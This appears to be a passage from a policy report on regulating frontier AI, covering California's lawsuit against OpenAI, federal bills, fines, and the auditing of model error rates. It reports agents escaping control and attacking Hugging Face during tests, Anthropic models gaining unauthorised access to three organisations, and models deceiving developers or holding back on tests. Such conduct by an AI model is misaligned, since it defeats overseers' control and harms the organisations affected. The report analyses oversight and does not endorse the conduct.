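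The two laws named on the front of the complaint are much older than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Californian cities and counties used the nuisance law against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. That case concerned paint already in people's homes, whereas much of the danger Bonta describes comes from attacks that have not yet happened.

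SB 53 could have offered another route, since it lets the attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published framework, even if no incident was reportable. But it allows only fines, of up to $1 million per violation, while the older laws let a judge order a company to change what it does.

Such an order is the main thing Bonta wants. In the complaint, he asks the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also seeks the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it instead counted a misleading statement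 once for every customer who received it, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion for each defendant.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. Anthropic's admission in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations gives his complaint some support. But a careful company may still have contained a risk that is common in the industry, and Bonta could sue other developers later.

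If Bonta wins, a judge will have to decide how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its experiments. SB 53 does not specify this, and the judge will probably need technical experts to define an adequate sandbox and check that OpenAI has built one.

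## How can an obligation be written so that it can be checked?

The judge in California's case against OpenAI may have to decide what counts as an adequate sandbox because the legislature did not. Legislators often leave such details open because they don't know which precaution is right, or expect the answer to change within a year. But this makes it hard to tell whether a company has met its obligation.

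### Who has to comply

A company needs to know whether a law covers it before it can obey. A threshold based on training computation works well for this because a developer knows how many operations it plans to run, but a fixed number gradually becomes a less reliable guide to a model's capability as training methods improve. Revenue is also easy to check, since accountants already audit it. However, it measures a company's size rather than the danger of its models, and a laboratory funded by investors could train a very capable model before it had sold anything.

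The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, combined tests of computation, revenue and spending. Its lowest tier covered anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer also had to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion had to let a licensed private body assess its safety continuously. Counting spending brings in some laboratories that sell little, but not those that sell nothing, because a developer had to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds. Officials could raise the thresholds but apparently not lower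 them, which they would need to do if training keeps getting cheaper.

Lawmakers could instead cover any model with a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. This matches their concern most closely, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies, so a developer that wants to avoid the obligations has a reason not to test. It seems better to require testing of a model when the computation used to train it exceeds a threshold, and to base any further obligations on the results.

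Critics say that all such rules favour large companies. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.02% of revenue from a developer earning $50 billion and 20% from one earning $50 million. The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, argued in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to large AI spending lets smaller innovators get on with their work. His argument is plausible at this assumed cost, because $10 million is about 3% of the yearly AI spending of a company that only just reaches the $1 billion threshold.

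Exemptions don't answer every version of the complaint. Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* thought the rules in a June draft of the legislation were too light. They called the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry and a handful of trillion-dollar companies", partly because it would have blocked state laws. Large developers can also gain by influencing the standards. The July bill required companies to follow widely accepted industry practices, which the leading developers largely create, so a newcomer with a different but equally safe method might have trouble getting it accepted.

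### A process, a result or a company's own promise

An inspector can easily check a duty to follow a process by asking for the record of a test, but the test may have been a poor one. A duty to achieve a result gets closer to what the public wants, if someone can measure the result. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. An inspector could order a timed drill to see whether the switch works on the company's own computers, but the drill would not show whether it would reach a copy running elsewhere.

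The FRONTIER Act's result was much harder to measure. Private assessors had to judge whether a very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defined as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expected its model to add $100 billion to the economy could call a 10% chance of a $1 billion disaster acceptable, because the expected cost would be only $100 million. To disagree, the assessor would need to dispute an economic forecast as well as a safety test. The people who might be harmed are also not necessarily the ones who would benefit.

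Better tests would help, but they are hard to write into law now. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private assessors by arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet and that nobody can say when a model has been tested enough to count as safe. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, makes a similar argument in an endorsement published by Capitol Releases. He expects fixed rules to fail because the technology changes too fast, and prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The speed of change is a better reason to update the tests often than to leave out the standard, because verifiers who compete for customers need something to stop them competing on leniency.

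Many lawmakers have settled for making developers keep their own promises. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and carry them out. This rewards vagueness. Suppose one developer promises "appropriate safeguards" and another promises not to release any model that completes more than two of ten specified hacking tasks until outsiders have failed to break its filters for 30 days. The second developer has told the public far more, but it is also the only one that an authority could easily catch breaking its word. A law can reduce this problem by setting minimum contents for every framework, and the July FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write them.

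### One duty, rewritten

"Take reasonable steps to prevent harmful errors" is a typical vague duty. For a company that sells an AI medical scribe, a lawmaker could replace it with something like this:

> Before supplying a new version of an AI scribe, and every six months afterwards, the company must have an independent tester run it on recorded consultations that the company has not seen. Two clinicians must compare each note with the recording. The company may supply the version only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one note in 1,000 names a wrong drug or dose. It must keep the recordings, notes and clinicians' marks for six years. If a customer finds any such error, the company must report it to the regulator within ten days.

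The rewritten duty has a scope (scribes' errors about drugs), a measure (the share of notes that two clinicians mark as wrong), a threshold, a list of evidence and several deadlines. An inspector who has never seen the software could prove a breach from the file.

The threshold also determines how much work the test takes. A scribe that got the drug wrong in one note in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of producing 3,000 notes without a mistake, so the company needs roughly 3,000 clean notes to pass. At five minutes a note, two clinicians would each spend 250 hours marking them, which a company selling to thousands of doctors can afford. But even a good scribe, one that made this mistake in only one note in 10,000, would fail about a quarter of the time. A larger sample that tolerated a few errors would be fairer but cost more.

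Because this duty is so precise, it would not cover missing information, such as the mental health details that scribes left out in Ontario's test. A company might even neglect such details to get drug names right. It therefore makes sense to keep the vague duty as well, for harms that nobody thought to list. Lawmakers would also have to justify the figure of one in 1,000, ideally by counting the mistakes in notes that doctors write without help.

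The duty works because a scribe does only one task. Nobody could write an equivalent duty for everything a general model does, but a law could require the model's developer to measure errors on a few common and risky tasks, such as summarising medical conversations, and give the results to the companies that build on the model.

### Trust but verify

AI changes so quickly that lawmakers who write precise rules too early may entrench ones that don't work. If they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma".

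California's SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The state trusts developers to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose what those precautions are based on. Public bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies tell them. According to the Carnegie report, the law is a first step, and California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort through incident reports.

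This is a sensible way to begin, but so far California has trusted developers more than it has verified their claims. The law doesn't require an independent audit, and it did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, which is probably the year's most useful evidence about loss of control. Because the law was designed to gather evidence, it should at least have required that report. Ziosi and the other contributors do want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the organisations that test models.

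"Trust but verify" also needs a way to turn evidence into rules. A legislature could set a date in the law by which officials must replace the vaguest duties with measurable ones or explain why they can't. Without a deadline, the trial period could last indefinitely, and the companies would keep setting their own limits.

### When a duty takes effect

A duty can apply before training, before a company uses the model internally, before release or after something has gone wrong. Officials know the least before training, when they have only a plan to examine, and the most after an accident, when they can no longer prevent it. Release was the natural checkpoint when the main danger came from customers, but a check at that stage would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a company's own tests.

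SB 53's incident rules cover a loss of control only if someone is hurt. Such rules can apply earlier if they drop that condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft of the federal bill required no actual harm, although it left out models that deceive their developers. The July FRONTIER Act covered loss of control without requiring injury and added deception. OpenAI would probably have had to report its escaped agents under the July definition.

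A law that grants emergency powers also needs to define when they can be used. In October Anthropic confirmed that it had shown Congress its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

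*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and that the company's business interests had prevailed. The word "imminent" is a problem because a model that could help design a pathogen may sit harmlessly on a server for months until the wrong person uses it, and officials might struggle to show that disaster was close on the day of release. A lower standard would let them act sooner, but also let them block more models that would never have hurt anyone. Dario Amodei's essay the following month appears to go further than his company's draft by calling for a power to block risky training.

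### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a programme for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic risks.

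| Bill | Sponsors | Main control | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | A licence: no release of an advanced model without approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government safety standards, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators inside the companies |
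| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Evaluations and a power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

The MONITOR Act's central duty would be the easiest to enforce, because a model either has approval or it doesn't. As with any licence, the difficulty lies in the test for approval. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. That could at least give developers a published procedure. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the senator had praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

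The SAFE AI Act would instead send in government staff to test models before internal use as well as before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another federal proposal, notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. But it warns that a check before release is limited by the agency's capacity to keep up with every new model. The agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. If it fell behind, it would have to delay harmless models or approve models without testing them.

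Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of development. Under it, CAISI could make companies state limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on development inputs such as chips, and then keep to those limits. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Of these requirements, limits on inputs would be by far the easiest to check, while a limit on capability growth would depend on estimates as uncertain as METR's. "Meaningful" oversight needs rewriting in the same way as "reasonable steps", for example as a requirement that a named employee approve every training run above a certain size and record the reasons.

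The bill's sponsors describe it as a minimum that states may exceed. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said developers should show "they've done their homework" before powerful systems are widely used. The bill would also make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions.

Its biggest weakness, according to Hashim and colleagues, is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. If AI keeps advancing at twice its earlier pace, those 18 months will bring as much progress as three years did before. Part of the delay is hard to avoid, because officials have to write standards and hire people who can test models. But companies could start keeping records and reporting incidents within weeks, so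 there is little reason to delay those duties.

The revised FRONTIER Act requires the least, so officials would have less to get wrong and less to enforce. Without a federal standard, two verification organisations could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and neither would be clearly wrong.

Senate leaders have been negotiating a fourth approach, which would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). On its own, this duty would be about as hard to check as "reasonable steps", but the negotiators also want the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. State lawmakers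 may act first. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports new Californian proposals on self-improving AI and independent oversight of frontier developers.

### Fines and the chance of getting caught

A company that cared only about money would obey a rule if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeded the cost of complying. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue and obeying a rule would cost it $20 million a year.

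| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of revenue | Chance of detection above which obeying is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% | None: obeying costs more even if detection is certain |
| July FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 0.73% | 5.5% |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 3% | 1.3% |

The $20 million figure is invented, and a regulator may impose much less than the maximum fine. Companies also care about their reputation and their staff. Still, the gap is so wide that the conclusion about California holds for almost any plausible cost. A single $1 million fine could not make a developer that cared only about profit spend $20 million. The EU's maximum fine could, even if the authorities caught only one offender in 50.

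Raising the chance of detection from 1% to 10% deters such a company as much as a fine ten times larger. A checkable duty therefore makes every fine more effective, because an inspector can find a missing test report far more easily than a failure to act reasonably. Daily fines also depend on how long a breach lasts. Under the July bill, a company that skipped a test to save $20 million and corrected the breach after 20 days would owe at most $20 million.

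Fines for releasing a forbidden model need to be larger still, because a company that obeys the ban loses sales. An earlier bill would have set a minimum fine of $1 million a day for deploying a model without taking part in government testing. That now seems too low to hurt the largest companies, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged it high enough. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so a model responsible for a tenth of its sales would bring in nearly $14 million. Even the $10 million a day that the July FRONTIER Act set for defying an emergency order is less than that, though the cost of running the model would reduce the company's gain. The bill made wilful violations a crime, which would probably worry executives more than the fine.

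### Protecting developers from the regulator

An official who can halt a model can destroy a large part of a company's value, perhaps by mistake or as a favour to a rival. The July FRONTIER Act had unusually detailed protections against this. To suspend or restrict a model, the commerce secretary would have to state the reasons, the exact restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. Before a provisional order, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close to allow it. The order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and last 90 days, and the secretary could extend it only by making a fresh finding.

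The developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington and appeal that court's decision. Congress would receive a copy of every order. The bill also barred federal officials from using any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, so they could not avoid these steps by using a different law.

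Such rules also help the public, because an official who must give written reasons is less likely to act without any. But they favour whichever side has more lawyers and engineers. A small agency might have only weeks to assemble its evidence against a company that built the model and knows it far better. If the agency wasn't ready after 90 days, a justified order could lapse. The rules could pause the deadline whenever the developer was slow to hand over records, which would give the company a reason to cooperate.

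Developers also worry about confidentiality. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft's audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk. The July bill let developers black out sensitive passages in the reports they published, while the assessors saw everything. It would also have exempted assessment reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Developers can reasonably hide instructions for getting round a model's filters or the details of a training method. An error rate or the date of a failed test reveals much less, and if a company could black those out too, the public would have to take its word that it had obeyed.

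## What would an audit have to verify about a model's errors?

Suppose the law requires a company that sells an AI scribe to publish the scribe's error rate, and the company reports 0.1%. That could mean that one note in 1,000 contains a mistake, that one sentence in 1,000 does, or that doctors complain about one note in 1,000. An auditor has to find out which of these the company means before checking whether the figure is right.

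### What a single number leaves open

An audit needs a definition of error that leads two people marking the same note to the same answer. They will easily agree that a wrong drug is an error, but a missing detail counts as one only if somebody has already decided what a complete note contains. The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per statement or per note. If a note contains 30 factual statements and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the note has about a 3% chance of containing at least one error, and the company could truthfully advertise either number.

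People and AI systems that mark the notes will also make mistakes. In the programming experiment that Kreitmeir and Raschky cite, people overlooked ChatGPT's errors 39% of the time. AI markers are cheaper but can raise false alarms. If a scribe gets one note in 1,000 wrong and an AI marker wrongly flags 1% of the good notes, then in a test of 3,000 notes the marker will flag about 30 good notes and at most a handful of bad ones. Clinicians should therefore check every note the marker flags, plus a random sample of those it passes.

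The test notes have to resemble the ones doctors will use. A scribe probably makes fewer errors when actors read a script in a quiet room than when a child is crying and two relatives are talking at once. Supply Ontario's two simulated consultations showed that the approved scribes made errors, but nobody could calculate a reliable error rate from them. Testing unusually hard cases, such as drugs with similar names, is also a good way to find faults, but a scribe's error rate on them isn't its rate in ordinary use, so the auditor should report the two separately.

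Adding up errors of different severity can hide a rise in the serious ones. Suppose an update cuts misspelt names from 40 per 1,000 notes to 20 but raises wrong doses from one to two. The total falls from 41 to 22, yet patients are in more danger. Auditors should agree on grades of severity before they see any results, and publish a rate for each grade.

An error rate also applies to a particular set-up. The scribe company writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each consultation, and may connect the model to tools such as a drug database. Changing either can change the errors, so the auditor has to record both, along with the exact version of the model. Published results also need dates, because developers may revise them. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised some of Astra's published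 figures after launch and kept changing others. A developer may have good reasons to correct a figure, but an auditor needs to see the earlier figure and an explanation for the change.

### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a widely quoted "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test behind it. Software wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics, in fields such as health, law and engineering, and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models had to answer from memory, without web access, and were told to answer only if confident.

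Another AI model then compared each reply with a reference answer. One question asked for the energy content of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" counted as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, while an admission of uncertainty counted as no attempt. The firm calculates the rate like this:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

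The rate is calculated only from the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 | 15 | 10 | 15 ÷ 25 = 60% | 15% |
| Model B | 45 | 2 | 53 | 2 ÷ 55 = 4% | 2% |

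The results from autumn 2026 include models roughly similar to both of these. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting (which controls how much the model reasons before it answers). Yet only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4% at medium effort.

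Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. It therefore answered about 12% incorrectly, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%. That rate is based on only the 630 or so questions Fable failed to get right, so chance alone could move it by four points either way. This makes the gap between Fable and Astra weak evidence of a real difference.

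Whether Fable or Carbon is the better choice depends on whether the user can check the answers. Someone who can may prefer the model that answers more questions correctly, while someone who can't may prefer the one that more often declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. But a model could score zero by refusing every question, so a low rate doesn't require any knowledge. The lowest rate on the previous version of the test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. An auditor therefore also needs the share of correct answers.

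Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". That rate covers only the questions Carbon did not answer correctly. Voss places Carbon among the models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all the questions. Neither figure predicts how often Carbon will mislead an ordinary user, who mostly asks easier questions and can let the model search the web.

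A single model can have different error rates at different settings. Artificial Analysis' late October report on Carbon gave a rate of 11% at high effort, nearly three times the rate at medium effort, so a company could advertise the rate from one setting while selling the model at another.

Changes to the test also make scores hard to compare over time. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. In October the firm cut the test to 3,000 questions, dropping those that had become too easy, correcting others and adding new ones. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that scores on the two versions are "not directly comparable", so November's 59% does not show that OpenAI's models have started guessing more again.

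Auditors could still copy parts of the firm's design. The firm publishes its formula and some of its questions but keeps the rest private so that developers can't train models on them. When the current version launched, 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions. If a later model does much better on the public ones, an auditor will have reason to suspect that its developer trained it on them.

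### Why the figures don't belong in one league table

In a 2025 study led by the BBC, the European Broadcasting Union tested something closer to everyday use by asking AI assistants questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters marked about 3,000 answers from four assistants. The assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. That figure includes every answer with at least one significant problem, most often a missing or misleading source. About 20% of answers had major inaccuracies. Companies have since replaced the products tested, so the study is more useful as a model for an audit than as a guide to how today's assistants perform.

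The software company Vectara instead gives a model a document to summarise and looks for statements that the document doesn't support. TheDayAfterAI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7% on this test in October 2025.

Ranking all these figures together would wrongly put an old Gemini model far ahead of the strongest models of late 2026, because summarising a document is much easier than recalling obscure facts without looking them up. Vectara also divides by all summaries, while Artificial Analysis divides only by the questions a model failed to answer correctly.

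Artificial Analysis uses other definitions in its own legal and medical tests. In the legal test, three AI judges mark work on 120 tasks, and a judge's approval is disregarded if the work contains a material hallucination. Because the hallucination must be material, the score takes severity into account. In the medical test, an answer about a patient's records fails if it contradicts the record or leaves something out, so a model could fail without stating anything false.

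To compare two models fairly, an auditor has to give both the same questions and tools and use the same grader. A regulator that wants comparable figures from several companies would have to specify all three or run the tests itself.

### How many answers an auditor has to check

If each answer independently has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that *n* answers are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An auditor who finds no errors can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would make that result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So after 300 answers with no errors, the auditor can conclude that the error rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below about 0.1%.

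Even 0.1% can mean a great many errors. A chatbot that gives a billion answers a day would still make a million mistakes daily.

Very low error rates also take a lot of work to verify. To support Pieces Technologies' advertised rate of less than one severe hallucination in 100,000, clinicians would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work for one person.

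A good scribe that makes one serious mistake in 10,000 notes would fail a 3,000-note test about a quarter of the time if the test allowed no serious mistakes. Allowing one raises the scribe's chance of passing to about 92%, but the sample has to grow to about 4,750 notes to prove the same limit of 0.1%.

These calculations assume that the answers are independent and that the marker catches every error. Running a scribe 100 times on each of 30 recordings produces 3,000 notes, but they cover only 30 consultations. If markers overlook 39% of errors, as people did in the programming experiment, an auditor who has 3,000 notes with no marked errors can conclude only that the error rate is below about 0.16%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 4,900 such notes.

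A large sample may also reveal little about a small group. If 2% of the consultations in a test involve children, 3,000 notes will include only about 60 for children. Even if all 60 are correct, the error rate for children could be as high as 5%. To be as sure about children as about patients overall, the auditor would need 3,000 notes from children's consultations.

### Errors that grow after the test

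Many AI products look up documents before they answer. Software searches an index of, say, hospital guidelines and passes the closest matches to the model. If the company rebuilds the index and the search starts returning less suitable passages, the model may make more mistakes. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives an example in which such a rebuild raises the hallucination rate from 4% to 9% while the model's weights stay the same. An auditor who returned only when the company changed the model would miss the rise.

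Paul and Nandy argue that the EU AI Act has this blind spot. The Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", and they think rebuilding an index would not qualify. They say the high-risk rules take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed those rules to December 2027 at the earliest.

They may be too pessimistic about the law. The Act defines a substantial modification partly by whether the original assessment foresaw the change and whether the change affects the system's compliance, and the definition doesn't mention weights. A regulator could argue that an unplanned rebuild that more than doubles the error rate qualifies, although a routine rebuild the company had described in advance probably would not. The Act will also require providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, which Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A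 Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, call a rare example of continuous auditing. But the provider does the monitoring itself, so an outsider still has to check that it looks for the right errors and reports what it finds.

An auditor needs only a small sample to detect a rise in a model's rate of bad answers from 4% to 9%. Comparing about 380 answers from before a change with 380 from after it gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the rate hasn't changed. One chatbot that Paul and Nandy studied answers 12,000 queries a day. At that volume, each sample is about 3% of one day's output, and the rise would add 600 bad answers a day.

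To notice a rise in rare errors from 0.1% to 0.2% of answers with the same reliability, the auditor would need about 23,500 answers from before the change and as many from after it. A company that ran independent tests every month would have nearly an even chance of at least one false alarm a year. It should therefore confirm an alarm with a second sample before it withdraws a product, unless the suspected errors are dangerous.

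Paul and Nandy propose software that runs 43 checks as a company builds, releases and operates its system. In two deployments, it found the same 12 problems as a manual audit by experts and took 18 hours of labour instead of 72. This is encouraging, but 12 problems make a small test, and the comparison can't show whether the software would catch faults the experts missed. People also have to choose the thresholds, and Paul and Nandy want companies to record each choice so that others can challenge it. Such a record would help an auditor more than a bare certificate.

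### Auditing the company, the model and the application

Mökander and colleagues think no single audit can cover generative AI, because one company develops a model and many others adapt it. They propose that outsiders audit the developer, the model before others build on it, and each application. An investigation into why AI scribes' notes list the wrong drugs could use all three audits.

An audit of the company would establish whether it tests every version, who can stop a release, what happened after a failed test and whether customers' complaints reach the engineers. It needs the most access to staff and internal documents. It can't produce an error rate, since a well-run company may still have an inaccurate model. Mökander and colleagues accept that such an audit affects false outputs mostly indirectly.

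An audit of the model would test it on a range of tasks and combine the results. It could measure how often the model invents details when it summarises a transcript, which a scribe company needs to know before choosing a model. Mökander and colleagues recommend testing characteristics that relate to a specific risk, carry over to real products and are measurable with existing methods. The results may still not carry over very well, because a model that summarises tidy transcripts accurately may fail on garbled ones, and a test of the model alone won't detect speech software that attributes words to the wrong person. The overall score will also depend heavily on which tasks the auditor includes.

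An audit of the application should check both the scribe's drafts and the notes that doctors approve against real consultations. If 1% of drafts name the wrong drug and doctors catch four out of five of these errors, 0.2% of approved notes will still name the wrong drug. The error rate in approved notes measures the risk to patients, but the auditor also needs the rate in drafts to judge the software's accuracy, because doctors correct some of its errors before approving the notes.

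Mökander and colleagues argue that developers can best deal with some risks, such as those from training data, before the model reaches applications. They are answering the objection that auditors should examine only applications, because harm depends on how people use a model. Auditing the model also has a practical advantage. If 50 scribe companies use the same model and it confuses two drugs, each may see only a few cases and blame its own product. An auditor of the model could find the fault once, and the developer could correct it for everyone.

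A fixed limit on errors makes most sense for an application. Mökander and colleagues doubt that anyone can write standards covering all the harms a general model might cause, so they prefer open-ended searches for risk when auditing companies and models, and checks against set standards when auditing applications.

### What an auditor's checklist should contain

An average error rate can hide errors that fall mainly on one group. Mökander and colleagues cite a study of commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs. The software was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the companies quickly improved it after the researchers published their findings. Mökander and colleagues attribute the gap to poor risk management rather than a limit of the technology. An auditor of a scribe should compare its errors across patients with different accents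 and languages, and include patients whose speech is hard to understand.

Complaints show auditors where to look for errors, but they don't give an error rate. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving citations that AI had made up, up from about 200 a year earlier. Nobody knows how many legal documents lawyers prepared with AI, so an auditor can't turn this count into a percentage. The increase also doesn't prove that models became less accurate, because more lawyers may have used them and more judges may have checked citations.

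An auditor should test each repair separately. If a company says its AI scribe no longer confuses two drugs, the auditor should rerun the recording that exposed the fault and then try new recordings with other similar drug names, because the scribe may have learned only a single exception. The auditor should also repeat the general test, in case the repair caused new errors elsewhere.

The company should keep dated records for every item below, since a court may later want them as evidence.

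| Item | What the auditor should verify |
|---|---|
| Measured rate | What counts as an error, who marked the answers, where the sample came from and which version, system prompt and tools the company used; the rate with its margin of error, and how often the system declined to answer |
| Severity | A separate rate for each grade of harm, using grades that the auditor set before the test |
| Differences between groups | A rate for each group the errors might affect, from a sample large enough to support it |
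| Known faults and repairs | A list of faults with dates, and test results for each repair on new cases of the same kind |
| Complaints | Whether users can easily report an error, how many reports arrived, how many answers the system gave in that period and what the company did about each serious report |
| Monitoring after release | Which changes trigger a new test, how many answers the company samples, what rise in errors would make it act and who can withdraw the product |

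## How much access does an auditor need?

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Anyone who buys an AI scribe can test how often it names the wrong drug. The company's list of known faults is harder to check, because an outsider can read it only if the company agrees or the law compels disclosure.

### From the public product to the company's files

The public product is the easiest thing to test. An auditor with an ordinary account can send it prompts and count the bad answers, and the company can't prepare if it doesn't know which customer is the auditor. But if the product refuses to help with a cyberattack, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the request.

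To find out how much a model could help a hacker who gets past its safeguards, an auditor needs to test it without its filters, ideally in a version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse requests. If that version can't complete the tasks in a hacking test, the model probably wouldn't help such a hacker much. Auditors call testing with or without safeguards black-box access, because they see only the model's inputs and outputs.

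White-box access lets auditors examine a model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. They can also train the model further to see whether a hidden ability appears. This may help them judge whether a model that did badly on a test lacks the ability or is holding back, though the methods are still unreliable.

Training data can show where a behaviour came from and whether the developer trained the model on the questions in a published test. An auditor would also need this data to check OpenAI's assurances to Amnesty International about personal data.

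With access to company records and staff, an auditor can learn what the developer knew and did. Interviews can show whether employees follow the written rules, and records of computer use might reveal a model that nobody had mentioned.

An auditor with deep access can still reach the wrong conclusion by examining the wrong thing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an "abstraction error". A developer has many models, including research versions and tools for its own staff, so a clean report on its flagship product may be accurate and still miss its most dangerous system.

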